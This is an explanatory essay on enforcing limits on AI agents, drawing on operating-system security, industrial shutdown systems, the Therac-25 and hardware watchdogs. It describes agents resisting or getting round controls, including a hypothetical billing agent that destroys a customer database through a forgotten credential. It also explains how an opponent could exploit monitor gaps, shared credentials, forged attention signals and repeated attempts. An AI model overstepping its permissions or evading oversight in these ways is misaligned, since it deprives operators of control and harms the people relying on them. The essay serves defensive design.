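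The two arguments call for different remedies. Making a system uncertain about what humans want does not address a habit that involves no calculation. A developer can instead close the uncovered path before training begins, or withhold the reward when an attempt uses it. Withholding the reward works only if someone detects every such attempt, because training will otherwise reinforce the undetected ones. Reducing false refusals also helps, since a check that blocks only bad actions takes away less of the agent's legitimate reward.

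Maier and colleagues go further and call resistance to control a "systematically favored strategy" for agents under optimisation. They argue that developers can't reliably train it away, because no written objective captures exactly what they want and no trained model satisfies its objective exactly. They conclude that there should be a limit on how far anyone optimises general-purpose systems. The selection argument alone does not support a claim this strong. Training selects for avoiding a control only if the control comes into play during training and the agent has some way around it. The mathematical results behind their prediction of severe failure hold for particular families of probability distributions, and they concede that nobody can tell in advance which case applies to a real system. The selection argument does show that a reachable control can lose its effect over a long training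 run, even if the system did not initially tend to avoid it.

Tests and incidents in 2025 and 2026 showed AI agents acting outside limits that people had set for them. This evidence cannot show how often this happens in ordinary use, because many of the tests deliberately put an agent's task in conflict with a limit, and some incidents are more likely to come to light than others. It also cannot show whether the behaviour came from a calculated incentive, a trained habit or a misunderstood instruction.

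## When can software enforce a limit that a program cannot bypass?

A computer enforces some limits in the same way whatever a program is trying to do, so an agent's reasons for overstepping them don't matter. Operating systems have needed such limits since people began sharing machines, because any user could write a program that read or destroyed the others' work.

### How an operating system protects its own rules

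The operating system is a program that shares memory and a processor with the programs it restricts, so some mechanism must allow only the operating system to change the restrictions.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the basic solution. The processor has a register, a small store inside the chip, that holds the starting address and length of the running program's memory. If these are 50,000 and 10,000, the program can use addresses 50,000 to 59,999, and the hardware blocks every other address. To keep the program from changing these numbers, the processor allows the register to be loaded only while a single bit, the privileged state bit, is on. The only instruction that turns this bit on also transfers control to the operating system in the same step, at an entry point fixed in advance, so the program itself never runs with the privilege.

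Modern processors work on the same principle, but they have several privilege levels and set permissions for many small blocks of memory. The *kernel* is the part of the operating system that runs with full privilege. To open a file or send data over the network, a program has to call the kernel, which performs the operation.

Separate accounts build on this arrangement. The kernel keeps a record of each program's account in its own memory, where the program can't change it. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel checks whether that account may use it. If the agent on the billing server sends a valid command to edit the permission check, the kernel returns an error because the agent's account has no right to write to that file. Administrator accounts override most of these restrictions, so the protection lasts only as long as the agent can't obtain an administrator's rights.

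### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out what a mechanism must achieve to enforce a limit that programs cannot bypass. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, but existing defences mostly kept outsiders away from the machine. Anderson's panel focused on malicious users who had legitimate access and could write and run any program. An AI agent with a shell is in much the same position.

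The panel recommended a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and entries such as "read" or "write". Anderson gives three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking.

The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because a program that can change it or its list can grant itself any right it lacks. The monitor inside the surrounding program on the billing server fails this requirement, since the agent's account can write to the monitor's memory.

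The check must always be invoked. Otherwise a program can use a route the check doesn't cover, even if the check never makes a mistake. Anderson adds that if designers exempt some programs from checking, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements.

It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise its owner would have no good reason to believe it is secure, even if it is. Attacking the system is a poor substitute for analysis. Anderson reports that every "tiger team" (a group assigned to break into a system) known at the time had succeeded, and points out that a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown.

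Anderson's panel used these requirements to judge GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the program called on the operating system for input and output. Most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the hardware check was not always invoked. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either. It had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several teams had broken into it, which showed that it could be tampered with.

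A reference monitor enforces its list of permissions as written, even if the list grants too much access. The concept also assumes that someone has identified every user correctly, secured the building and the communication lines, and supplied working hardware.

### Permissions, defaults and exceptions

Three of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles for protection mechanisms bear directly on whether a program can bypass a limit.

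*Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object for authority. This includes accesses during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which designers easily forget. Relying on the stored result of an earlier check is also risky, because the permission may have changed since. If a system approves an agent's access at nine o'clock and reuses that result all day, the agent keeps its access until the next morning even if an administrator revokes the permission at ten.

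A *fail-safe default* refuses access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this approach because it makes mistakes safer and easier to notice. If an administrator leaves a legitimate action off the list of permitted actions, the system refuses it and somebody soon complains. With a list of forbidden actions, the system allows any harmful action the administrator forgot to include, and in normal use nobody may notice. Rules that block particular commands by their text, including some of Claude Code's, have this weakness. Engineers also use the term for machines that go to a safe state when they lose power or a signal.

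*Least privilege* gives each program only the rights its job requires. This limits the damage an error can cause and leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse.

Exceptions make software limits harder to enforce. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) describes the print queue on a military computer. The kernel forbids a program working at a high level of secrecy to alter or delete files at a lower level, since it could leak information by doing so. The print program has to read files at every level, so it runs at the highest and can't delete the lower-level files it has printed. Designers solve this by exempting the print program from the rule, and in one system they also exempted backup and network software.

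The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security rule to hold. With these exemptions, it includes both the kernel and the print program. Rushby objected that nobody had specified precisely what to prove about such a combination.

Rushby's alternative starts from a system in which every component has its own computer and the designer chooses which wires connect them. Most components in such a system could misbehave without endangering the rest. A *separation kernel* reproduces this on one processor by giving each component an environment that it can't distinguish from its own machine and letting it communicate only through the channels provided. A few small components that guard the channels apply the policy about who may see what, and the kernel contains none of that policy.

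Rushby illustrates the design with a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. User data has to pass through the encryption unit, but the two sides must also exchange unencrypted packet headers through a bypass. The software on the computer's side is too large to verify, so a small program called a censor inspects the bypass and lets through only what looks like legitimate header traffic. The censor reduces possible leaks to an acceptable rate but doesn't eliminate them.

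A language model is also far too large to verify, but the same arrangement can confine it, with small verified components at each exit from the unverified model. The kernel's size need not be an obstacle. One separation kernel, built at Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, took up about 5,000 words of memory. Its designers kept it simple partly by banning *direct memory access*, in which a device such as a disk controller writes to memory without going through the processor's protection.

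### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor can enforce only certain kinds of rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers mechanisms that monitor a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. These mechanisms can base their decisions only on what the program has done so far, not on what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

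In Schneider's notation, a rule *P* applies to the set Π of all the runs a program could have. A monitor sees one run at a time, so it can enforce *P* only if there is a test *p* for single runs such that Π satisfies *P* exactly when every run σ in Π passes *p*. The test must meet two further conditions:

- If a finite beginning of a run fails *p*, every continuation of it fails too. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a violation in the hope that later steps will make up for it.
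- If a run fails *p*, some finite beginning of it already fails. Otherwise the monitor would never reach a point at which it had grounds to act.

In computer science, a *safety property* is a rule that some definite bad thing never happens. A spending cap of €1,000 is an example. If an agent has paid €400 and €500 and then requests a payment of €200, a software monitor adds the amounts, gets €1,100, and stops the agent before the third payment.

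The monitor cannot enforce the rule "every request is eventually answered", because no finite stretch of the run breaks it. However long a customer has waited, the answer could still come at the next step. Adding a deadline of 100 steps makes the rule enforceable, since the monitor can halt the program before the step that would break the deadline, but the customer still gets no answer. A deadline of 60 seconds can't be enforced even in this way, because time keeps passing after the program halts.

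Limits on information flow fail for another reason. Suppose the billing agent posts a status message every afternoon, writing "finished" if a certain customer is in debt and "done" if not. Anyone who knows this learns about the debt, but a monitor detects only a harmless word. To detect the leak, the monitor would have to compare that run with one in which the customer had paid. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking all messages after the agent reads a customer file. This prevents the leak by that route but also blocks many messages the company wants the agent to send.

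| Rule | When a violation becomes visible | Can a monitor enforce it by stopping the program? |
|---|---|---|
| Spend no more than €1,000 | At the payment that would exceed the cap | Yes |
| Send nothing after reading a customer file | At the first attempt to send | Yes, if it covers every way of sending |
| Answer every request eventually | Never, since an answer may still come | No |
| Answer every request within 100 steps | When the steps run out | Yes, but the request stays unanswered |
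| Answer every request within 60 seconds | When the time runs out | No |
| Reveal nothing about customers' debts | Only when someone compares several runs | No, except through a stricter rule |

Schneider's result concerns monitors that can only stop a program. Monitors that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce some additional rules, but they still have to rely on what they observe.

Many people would like to impose the rule "do not deceive" on AI systems. Whether a monitor could enforce it depends on what "deceive" means. If it means asserting something the system believes to be false, each lie is a definite event in a single run. A monitor that could read the system's beliefs could stop the lie, but nobody can yet read a large model's beliefs reliably enough. If it means causing people to hold false beliefs, whether the system broke the rule also depends on what they would have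 believed if it had written something else. Checking that requires comparing runs, as checking information flow does.

A company can enforce a narrower rule, such as blocking any message that reports a completed backup unless the backup program has returned a success code. It could add similar rules for other kinds of false report, since Schneider shows that monitors used together enforce all their rules at once. None of these rules would stop the agent from misleading a manager with a selection of true statements.

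### What a machine-checked proof covers

Someone who analyses a program's code before it runs can draw conclusions about all its possible runs, which a monitor can't do. However, no general method can predict whether an arbitrary program will cause harm. The most thorough analysis of this kind for an operating system is of seL4, a small kernel whose developers have proved its main properties using software that checks every step of the proof. The effort is worthwhile for a kernel because, as Klein et al. (2014) point out, nothing protects a system from faults in its kernel, and any bug there could cause arbitrary damage.

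The central theorem is that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes and nothing more. According to the seL4 project, further proofs for some configurations establish that the code the processor runs matches the C code. Others show that an application can't change data without authorisation, interfere with another application's access to resources, or obtain information without permission. The last of these proofs covers an information-flow rule of the kind that Schneider's monitors can't enforce directly.

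The project has reported no functional correctness defects in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since it completed that proof in 2009. This is its own account, but it also reports defects in unverified configurations, including those for several processor cores, and small defects in every class of unverified code. The contrast is good evidence that the proof makes a practical difference.

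The proof rests on assumptions that people have to check by other means. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these among others:

- The hardware works as the model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of low-level code in the version for ARM processors are correct, as are about 1,200 lines of start-up code.
- Devices with direct memory access are absent or do not misbehave, for instance by overwriting the kernel.
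- The model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can leak. The developers know this to be false, because programs can also signal through timing, which the proof doesn't cover.

The list of assumptions can get shorter. *seL4*, an early paper on the proof, assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine code, was correct. Later proofs removed that assumption for some processors.

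Configuration matters just as much. If an administrator gives two components write access to each other's memory, the kernel will carry out their requests as specified, and neither will be protected from the other. seL4 can isolate an agent from a permission check only if whoever configures the system separates them. seL4's proofs also don't cover the permission check itself, which needs its own analysis.

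### Broad rights and no accountable user

Much of this applies unchanged to AI agents. Anderson's malicious user was intelligent, had legitimate access and could run any program, so a mechanism that holds against such a user doesn't depend on good intentions. A kernel checks a request against an account's rights in the same way whether a person or a language model wrote the request.

The hard part is deciding which rights to give a program. Anderson's principle limited a program to what an outside authority had approved for "the user on whose behalf the program is executed". Saltzer and Schroeder likewise call a *principal*, the holder of rights in a computer system, the "unit of accountability". The account belonged to a person whom an employer could question, dismiss or take to court. This kept many people from misusing rights they legitimately held, a kind of misuse that a reference monitor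 doesn't prevent.

An agent that runs under an employee's account receives the employee's rights without these restraints. A separate account makes the logs clearer and lets an administrator give the agent fewer rights. But the agent still has nothing to lose, and the employee may not know what it is doing at any given moment.

Least privilege is also hard to apply to an agent, because people use agents for jobs whose steps they haven't worked out. The developer of a payroll program can list the tables it reads and the files it writes. An agent told to find out why invoices are late might need the database, the mail server, the program code or the payment service. An operator who grants access only to the database will often have to step in, and so has a reason to grant all four. An employee with the same access would probably use a small part of it, slowly and in familiar ways, but an agent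 can try many combinations of permitted actions in a few minutes, and the monitor will allow every one.

Narrow tools make limits easier to enforce. Anderson thought that even the flawed computers of 1972 could support a secure query system, provided that trustworthy people had built it, every query went through the check, and users couldn't write their own programs. Similarly, a company can secure an agent that chooses among five fixed database queries much more easily than one with a shell, though the restricted agent would be much less useful.

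Rules that take account of earlier actions offer a compromise. Schneider notes that they can apply least privilege more finely than ordinary file permissions do. For example, a company could let its agent delete only the records that the agent created in the same session. Somebody still has to think of such rules in advance and identify every action they should cover.

### A sound check that misses a credential

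Suppose the company with the billing agent wants to protect its 40,000 customer records. The agent can delete records only through the permission check, which allows at most 20 deletions a day and only for accounts that a manager has closed. The check runs under its own system account on a verified kernel, and an expert has proved that its code enforces both limits.

The agent also holds a credential for the company that hosts the server. An administrator issued it so that the agent could add storage when invoices filled the disk, but the company's only type of storage credential also lets the holder delete storage. When a manager asks the agent to reduce hosting costs, the agent deletes a storage volume that looks like an old copy, which destroys the customer database.

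Every component worked correctly. The kernel kept the agent out of the check's account, the check would have blocked a 21st deletion, and the hosting company accepted a valid credential. The permission check met Anderson's requirements for requests sent to the database, but the company wanted to protect the records, which a request to the hosting company could destroy without invoking the check.

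Schneider warns of this problem with a rule against sending messages. The rule works only if its definition of "send" includes every way a program can send something, and some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. Here the check covered only delete commands to the database, while the company meant deletion to include any action that leaves the records unusable. Even within the database, the check's definition may be too narrow, because an agent that can update records freely can replace every name and address with a blank.

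More work on the check's code would not have prevented the loss. The company needs a list of every credential the agent holds or can obtain, with the most destructive action each one permits. It could then move the storage credential to the check's account, so that the agent has to request changes to storage as well. It could also block all network connections from the agent's account except those to the check, a fail-safe default that would make a forgotten credential useless from that account unless the check accepted it. The company has to repeat this process whenever the agent gets a new tool.

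As the company moves more credentials behind the check, the check has to handle storage, email and payments as well as database records, and it may grow too large for anyone to analyse completely. Based on Rushby's design, the company could instead use a separate small check for each service, with a kernel that keeps them apart. It would then have to verify several programs instead of one, but each would have a rule short enough to state exactly.

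## What do emergency stops and interlocks on machines show about independence?

Chemical plants and oil refineries also run on software that is too large, and changes too often, for anyone to verify completely. Their engineers add a second, smaller system that can shut a process down and that the first system can't overrule. Factories use emergency stops and *interlocks*, devices that keep one part of a machine from operating unless another part is in the right state. These industries have learned, partly from accidents, what makes one system independent of another and how designers lose that independence.

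### Two systems for one plant

Suppose a reactor vessel may burst at 20 bar. A *process control system* holds the pressure near 12 bar by continually adjusting pumps and valves. A *safety instrumented system* acts only if the pressure rises too high. It has its own pressure sensor, a *logic solver* that compares the reading with a limit of 16 bar, and a *final element*, a valve that cuts off the feed. The sensor detects the pressure, the logic solver decides whether to act, and the valve enforces the decision. The system protects the vessel only if all three work.

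The main international standard for such systems is IEC 61511. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reproduces its 2003 edition, and CENELEC's *Functional safety* (2017) contains the edition that replaced it. The 2003 edition requires a company to keep its process control system separate enough that it can't compromise the safety functions, unless the control system is also built to the standard. The control and safety systems may exchange information. The 2003 edition also requires a manual way to operate the final elements without going through the logic solver, and a process that has been shut down must stay down until someone resets it.

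If the two systems in the example shared one pressure sensor and it stuck at 12 bar, the process control system might keep feeding the vessel. The same fault would then cause the emergency and prevent the safety system from detecting it. The standard allows such sharing, but only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. The consultancy Kenexis says in its *Functional Safety Podcast* that the standard backpedals on "separation" almost immediately.

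A company may count its process control system as a layer of protection, but it may not claim that the system reduces risk tenfold or more unless it builds the system to the safety standard. One reason is that a fault in the system may have caused the problem in the first place. A similar limit seems right for the protection claimed from an AI model's refusals, which fail when the model fails. The figure of ten comes from industrial practice and has no special meaning for AI. Kenexis also warns that a standby controller does not count as redundancy. A standby that takes over the same program and the same readings will repeat any mistake in them.

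The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group, gives five reasons for separating the safety system from the process control system. Separation reduces failures that affect both systems, helps keep intruders and accidental edits out of the safety system, and makes the safety system easier to validate. It also leaves staff free to change the process control system, which they do far more often, and reduces the analysis needed to show that both systems are sound. The last two reasons apply strongly to AI agents, whose operators may change the model, the prompt or the tools every few weeks. If the safety check is separate, operators don't have to verify it again after each change.

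The guidance describes four common arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the two systems share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing, and often not even a supplier |
| Interfaced | A simple data link between the logic solvers |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the workstation on which engineers program both |
| Common | The logic solver itself |

In 2017, integrated designs were spreading, while designs classed as "common" were still rare. The 61508 Association states that cyber risk rises with integration. For example, if one workstation programs two logic solvers, anyone who controls it can reach both, even if they are in separate cabinets. Engineers who work on both systems may also carry the same misunderstanding into each, so under the guidance, separate teams, documents and test procedures are preferable.

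### The rules for a stop button

An emergency stop lets a person halt a machine when something unexpected happens. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) requires the stop to work at all times, to need only one human action, and to override every other function without impairing protective ones, such as the release of a trapped person. The stop must stay in effect until someone resets it by hand, and the reset alone must not restart the machine.

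The standard distinguishes two kinds of stop. A *category 0* stop removes power from the moving parts immediately. A *category 1* stop first brings them to rest under power and then removes it, which is safer for a machine that would otherwise coast or drop its load. But a category 1 stop depends on parts of the machine working properly while it slows down. Giving an AI system a minute to save its work before shutdown likewise depends on the system behaving properly during that minute, so a timer outside the system should end it.

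ISO also requires a design in which the person pressing the button doesn't have to consider the effects of the stop. This rule is hard to meet in computer systems. If halting the billing agent might leave 3,000 invoices half processed, a clerk who sees something odd will probably ask a manager first. A good stop therefore requires both a switch and work that can resume cleanly after an interruption.

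Designers may not use an emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards. An earlier edition of the ISO standard (ISO, 1996) described it as a backup measure. An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time, which a guard over a blade does not require.

For many years, American rules kept software out of the most urgent emergency stops. Control Design's *There's safety in machines* (2007) reports that the 1997 edition of NFPA 79, the National Fire Protection Association's standard for industrial machinery, required hard-wired electromechanical parts for category 0 emergency stops. Pressing the button opened its contacts and broke a circuit without going through a program. Software was distrusted partly because version tracking and controls on who could edit safety programs weren't good enough, according to Control Design's *Machine Safety Update*.

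If a machine had 20 hard-wired stops in series and one of them tripped, the machine stopped at once, but finding out which one had tripped could take a while. The 2002 edition allowed electronic logic and communication networks, provided that an approved body had listed them for the purpose. After any single failure, the equipment had to shut down safely, stay down until someone corrected the fault, and not start unexpectedly afterwards. It also had to protect people as effectively as hard-wired parts would. Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* (2006) traces the change to techniques that European companies had developed in the previous decade. American customers were slower to accept it. Control Design's *NFPA 79* found that a year later they still tended to ask for hard-wired controls.

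The 2002 rules still required electromechanical parts to make the final cut in power. The current standard for electrical stop devices (IEC, 2026) covers only those that latch mechanically, so the button stays in the stop position and no program has to record that someone pressed it. Software was introduced between the button and the power cutoff, both of which remained physical.

### Designs that stop when a signal is lost

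A stop that needs electricity will fail in a power cut. A *de-energise-to-trip* design avoids this by using an electric coil to hold the feed valve open against a spring. To stop the flow, the logic solver switches off the current, and the spring closes the valve. A cut cable or a blown fuse has the same effect. This is the mechanical version of a fail-safe default, since the dangerous state, an open valve, lasts only while the current is on. The design can't stop the flow if the valve has jammed open.

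The drawback is false shutdowns, because every loose connection now stops the plant. The Bureau of Indian Standards text requires designers to specify the highest rate of false shutdowns they will accept. False shutdowns affect safety as well as finances, since staff who lose production to them have a reason to bypass the safety system. For equipment that does not go to a safe state when it loses power, the standard requires a backup supply and ways to detect both a broken circuit and a loss of power.

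Some processes, such as flying an aircraft, stay safe only under active control. If an AI system balanced an electricity grid, a simpler controller would need to take over before anyone could safely switch the AI off.

A *dead-man's control* applies the same principle to a person's attention. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2006), a now-withdrawn European standard, calls it an enabling control. A separate switch can start the machine only while the operator holds the control, and the machine stops when the operator lets go. People defeat such devices, by taping down the handle, for instance, so the standard suggests requiring the operator to release the handle before each restart.

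Even a well-designed handle detects only that someone is pressing it. An employee who approves every request from an agent without reading it defeats the safeguard much as taping down the handle would. Unlike a lathe, an AI system might also be able to produce the signal itself. If the billing agent could send the hourly message that confirms a manager is watching, the safeguard would no longer depend on the manager. Chip licences that expire by default raise the same problem, because their effectiveness depends on who can renew them.

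### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, recounts how it gave six patients huge overdoses over about 20 months, starting in June 1985, and some of them died. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed 11 of the machines in the United States and Canada.

The machine could treat patients directly with a weak electron beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. It could also produce X-rays by firing a far more intense beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. The intense beam was extremely dangerous if it reached a patient without first hitting the target.

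Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) reports that AECL had added a computer to earlier models mainly for convenience. It set up the machine faster than a technician could, so hospitals could treat more patients each day. For the Therac-25, AECL removed many of the manual controls and the hardware interlocks. Software now set up the machine, tracked that setup, and was supposed to shut the machine down if it detected a dangerous state. If the program was wrong about the turntable's position, the safety check could be wrong in the same way.

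The Therac-25 entered service in 1983 and treated thousands of patients without known problems. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, its manufacturer, AECL, modified the machines in September 1985. That December, a modified machine injured a patient in Yakima, Washington, but people recognised the injury as the result of a malfunction only after they understood later accidents. In lecture slides on the case, Feitelson attributes the overdoses to *race conditions* in how the software read the operator's input. In a race condition, the result depends on the timing of events, so a program can behave correctly thousands of times and then fail when somebody types at a different speed.

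The best evidence for the interlocks comes from the Therac-20, an older model than the Therac-25. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the Therac-20 contained the same software error that was implicated in two Therac-25 deaths in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences, and the error killed no one on that machine. The two machines differed in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled experiment. The Therac-20's record also made its software look safer than it was, because the interlocks were responsible for a good part of that record. Leveson and Turner therefore reject the assumption that software is safe to reuse because people have used it extensively. They regard safety as a property of the whole system in which the software runs.

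They also object to accounts that blame only a software error. AECL corrected individual flaws as they were found, but this did not make the machine safe, because in complex software "there will always be another bug". The system as a whole therefore has to be safe even when the software is wrong. They also criticise the manufacturer's software practices and its slow response to users, who had found the problems. They accept that designers can build some protection into the software, and they recommend recording the reason for every design decision so that later engineers don't remove a protection without realising what it was for.

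AECL's eventual corrections included a hardware circuit that measured the radiation and stopped the beam after one pulse if the level was unsafe. Leveson and Turner explain that this provided independent protection against a wide range of software errors and hardware faults. The circuit responded to the dangerous output itself, so its designers did not have to predict which error would cause it. Few harmful actions by an AI agent have such a simple physical measure, although the amount of a payment and the number of deleted records are similar.

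Nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete. Many years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have. A backup controlled by software may look independent on a diagram but fail along with the program it is meant to correct.

### How often would a shutdown system fail?

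The Therac-25's errors were *systematic failures*, which result from flaws in a design and recur whenever the same conditions do. Engineers cannot predict their frequency from statistics. *Random hardware failures* come from wear and similar processes. Engineers cannot predict when each one will occur, but they can predict the average rate and so calculate how often these failures will disable a protection.

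The failures that matter most are hidden ones. A shutdown valve that has seized in the open position looks the same as a working valve until someone needs it. Suppose one complete channel, from sensor to valve, develops such failures at a rate λ of one in a million per hour, or about one every 114 years. Staff test it once a year and repair whatever they find. After *t* hours, the chance that it has failed is roughly λ*t*, which rises from zero just after a test to 0.0088 just before the next. With *T* = 8,760 hours between tests, the average chance of failure on demand is

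(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ λ*t* d*t* = λ*T*/2 ≈ 0.0044.

If a second channel can also shut the process down alone, and the two fail independently, the chance that both have failed after *t* hours is (λ*t*)². Averaged over the year, this is λ²*T*²/3, or about 0.000026. That is slightly more than 0.0044 squared because both channels' chances of having failed are highest at the same time, late in the year.

Real channels are seldom so independent. They may have valves from the same faulty batch, or the same technician may calibrate both sensors wrongly. The Bureau of Indian Standards text asks whether the deposits that plug a relief valve could also plug the sensors of the safety system. A *common-cause failure* is one event that disables several protections that were supposed to be independent. If β is the share of failures that affect both channels, the average becomes

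((1 − β)λ*T*)²/3 + βλ*T*/2.

With β = 10%, the first term is about 0.00002 and the second about 0.00044, for a total of 0.00046. The second channel was supposed to make failure about 170 times less likely but makes it less than ten times less likely. Shared failures account for 95% of the remaining risk because a single one disables both channels, while independent failures rarely coincide.

| Arrangement | Average chance of failure on demand | Roughly |
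|---|---|---|
| One channel, yearly test | 0.0044 | 1 in 230 |
| Two fully independent channels, yearly test | 0.000026 | 1 in 39,000 |
| Two channels, 10% shared failures, yearly test | 0.00046 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Three channels, 10% shared failures, yearly test | 0.00044 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Two channels, 5% shared failures, yearly test | 0.00024 | 1 in 4,100 |
| One channel, monthly test | 0.00037 | 1 in 2,700 |
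| One channel, no test for ten years | 0.043 | 1 in 23 |

Adding a third channel here would barely reduce the risk if the events that disable the first two also disable the third, whereas halving the proportion of failures that are common to the channels would nearly halve it. A company that already has two monitors on an AI agent would therefore usually gain more from removing something the monitors share, such as an administrator account or an underlying model, than from buying a third.

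IEC 61511 uses such averages to sort safety functions into four *safety integrity levels*, each allowing a tenth of the failures of the level below. By this calculation alone, the single channel falls in level 2. The pair would reach level 4 if the channels were fully independent, but with 10% shared failures it reaches only level 3. The standard also sets requirements for design and management, partly because the calculation leaves out systematic failures, such as software bugs. Two copies of the same program contain the same bugs, so the second adds no protection against them.

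The last two rows show the effect of testing. One channel tested monthly does slightly better than two imperfectly independent channels tested yearly. Without tests, hidden failures accumulate, and after ten years the channel has about an 8% chance of no longer working. The tests have to include the final element, the valve, or its faults will accumulate undetected while the tests keep passing. Testing the valve is inconvenient in a running plant, and Kenexis describes refinery valve-testing equipment that ended up rotting on loading docks.

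The off switch for an AI system can decay in the same way. A credential expires, a server moves to another circuit, or the only employee who knew the procedure leaves, and nothing looks different until someone tries to use the switch. An institution's authority to stop a system should also be tested, for similar reasons.

### Random faults and deliberate opponents

All these figures assume that emergencies occur independently of whether the protection is working. The timing of a rise in pressure doesn't depend on whether the valve has jammed, but an opponent that can tell when the valve has jammed can wait until then to act.

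With yearly tests, the single channel is out of action in 0.44% of emergencies that occur at random moments. An opponent that can tell when the channel has failed, and can wait ten years, has about an 8.4% chance of getting an opening. It may not need a fault, because bypassing the channel for testing also creates an opening, and does so on a schedule. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives test bypasses, with an alarm while they are in use, as an example of what a design may need.

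The 10% share of common failures also loses its meaning against an opponent. Engineers can estimate that share for random faults from experience with similar equipment, but an opponent looks for whatever the two channels have in common. If it finds a password that opens both, the second channel adds no protection against that attack. Industry already faces this problem. In 2017, attackers targeted the safety shutdown system of an industrial plant in an incident known as Triton. Whether a given AI system would behave like an opponent is uncertain, but if it does, a failure rate measured on random faults is of little use for estimating the risk.

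The structural lessons apply to opponents better than the numbers do. Separate sensors, a safe state that needs no signal, and routine tests of the whole chain help against both faults and opponents, though the tests need irregular timing or backup protection while they run.

*AI Guardrails*, a white paper from the University of York, considers what AI developers can borrow from safety engineering. The university's announcement, *New white paper* (2024), suggests that "guardrails" may be too simple an idea of how to control the risks of AI. It proposes using safety engineering to develop more specific and detailed strategies, especially for general-purpose systems.

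Engineers test a road barrier with a vehicle of a known weight, at a known speed and angle, so a buyer knows what it should stop. A similarly specific claim about an AI control would state the system, its tools and credentials, what it knows about the control, and how many attempts it gets. The number of attempts alone can change whether the control is adequate. If a filter has an independent 99% chance of stopping each forbidden request, a system that can make 500 attempts has a more than 99% chance of getting at least one through.

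## How can chips and separate processors enforce limits on an AI system?

Chip designers are trying to give AI systems an independent safety system like those in chemical plants. Some put it on a separate processor that monitors the agent. Others build it into the chip that does the AI system's arithmetic, where it limits how much computing the system gets but doesn't examine what the system does.

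### A watchdog on its own processor

NVIDIA (2026) launched its Open Agent Safety Platform in September, after several AI developers reported that agents had broken out of their test environments. The platform combines a software runtime, OpenShell, with a hardware watchdog, Sentry.

OpenShell applies several old principles of computer security to agents. It runs each agent in a sandbox, where the kernel restricts access to files and the network, and it refuses any access that no rule permits. A separate program, the supervisor, checks each request that leaves the sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the supervisor can let an agent read from a service while blocking it from writing to the same service. The supervisor also keeps the real credentials and adds one to a request only after the request passes the checks. Under OpenShell, the agent on the billing server would never hold the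 storage credential that let it destroy the customer database, though somebody would still have to write a rule against deleting storage.

In its October description of the design, NVIDIA (2026) also lists two components that manage the rules. A gateway manages policies for many sandboxes, and a policy prover checks whether a policy's permissions stay below a ceiling that the organisation has set. If they don't, the prover can identify a specific action that the policy allows but the ceiling doesn't. This could catch a permission that an administrator granted by mistake. But the prover relies on a model of what each permission allows, so if the model omits that a storage credential can also delete storage, the prover won't account for it.

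The sandbox and the agent share a processor and a kernel, and a flaw in that kernel could expose the controls to the agent. Sentry therefore runs on BlueField-4, a *data processing unit*, which is a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. In the design NVIDIA (2026) describes, BlueField-4 sits on the only path between the agent's machine and the model. The agent needs a reply from the model before each new step, so Sentry can halt it by closing that path. This is a good place for a control because an agent that bypassed it would lose access to the model, unless it could reach a model by another route.

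In Sentry, a gateway program called Tower decrypts the agent's traffic and compares each request with the operator's rules. Another program, Argus, reads the server's memory from outside and checks whether the agent's software is still the approved version. Specialised AI models also classify the agent's messages to detect changes in its behaviour. These classifiers and the operator's preset rules determine when to restrict or isolate the agent, and BlueField's hardware enforces the decision.

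NVIDIA claims that Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* noted at the launch that the company had given few details of how Sentry works. How much that speed helps also depends on the kind of harm. If Sentry isolates an agent 5 milliseconds after the agent starts copying data over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, at most 62.5 megabytes get out, a tiny fraction of a large model's weights. But a command to delete a database fits into one short message and may take effect within those 5 milliseconds.

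Sentry can stop such a command only if it checks the message before delivery. NVIDIA says the classifiers can work *inline*, on the path of the traffic, or *out of band*, beside it. An inline check can hold the message until the check finishes, so even a slow one can prevent the deletion. An out-of-band check doesn't delay the agent's work, but it can only limit what happens after delivery. Either response takes longer if a person has to make the decision. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports NVIDIA's statement that one partner's product lets a business revoke an agent's access within seconds. That presumably excludes the time it takes somebody to notice a problem.

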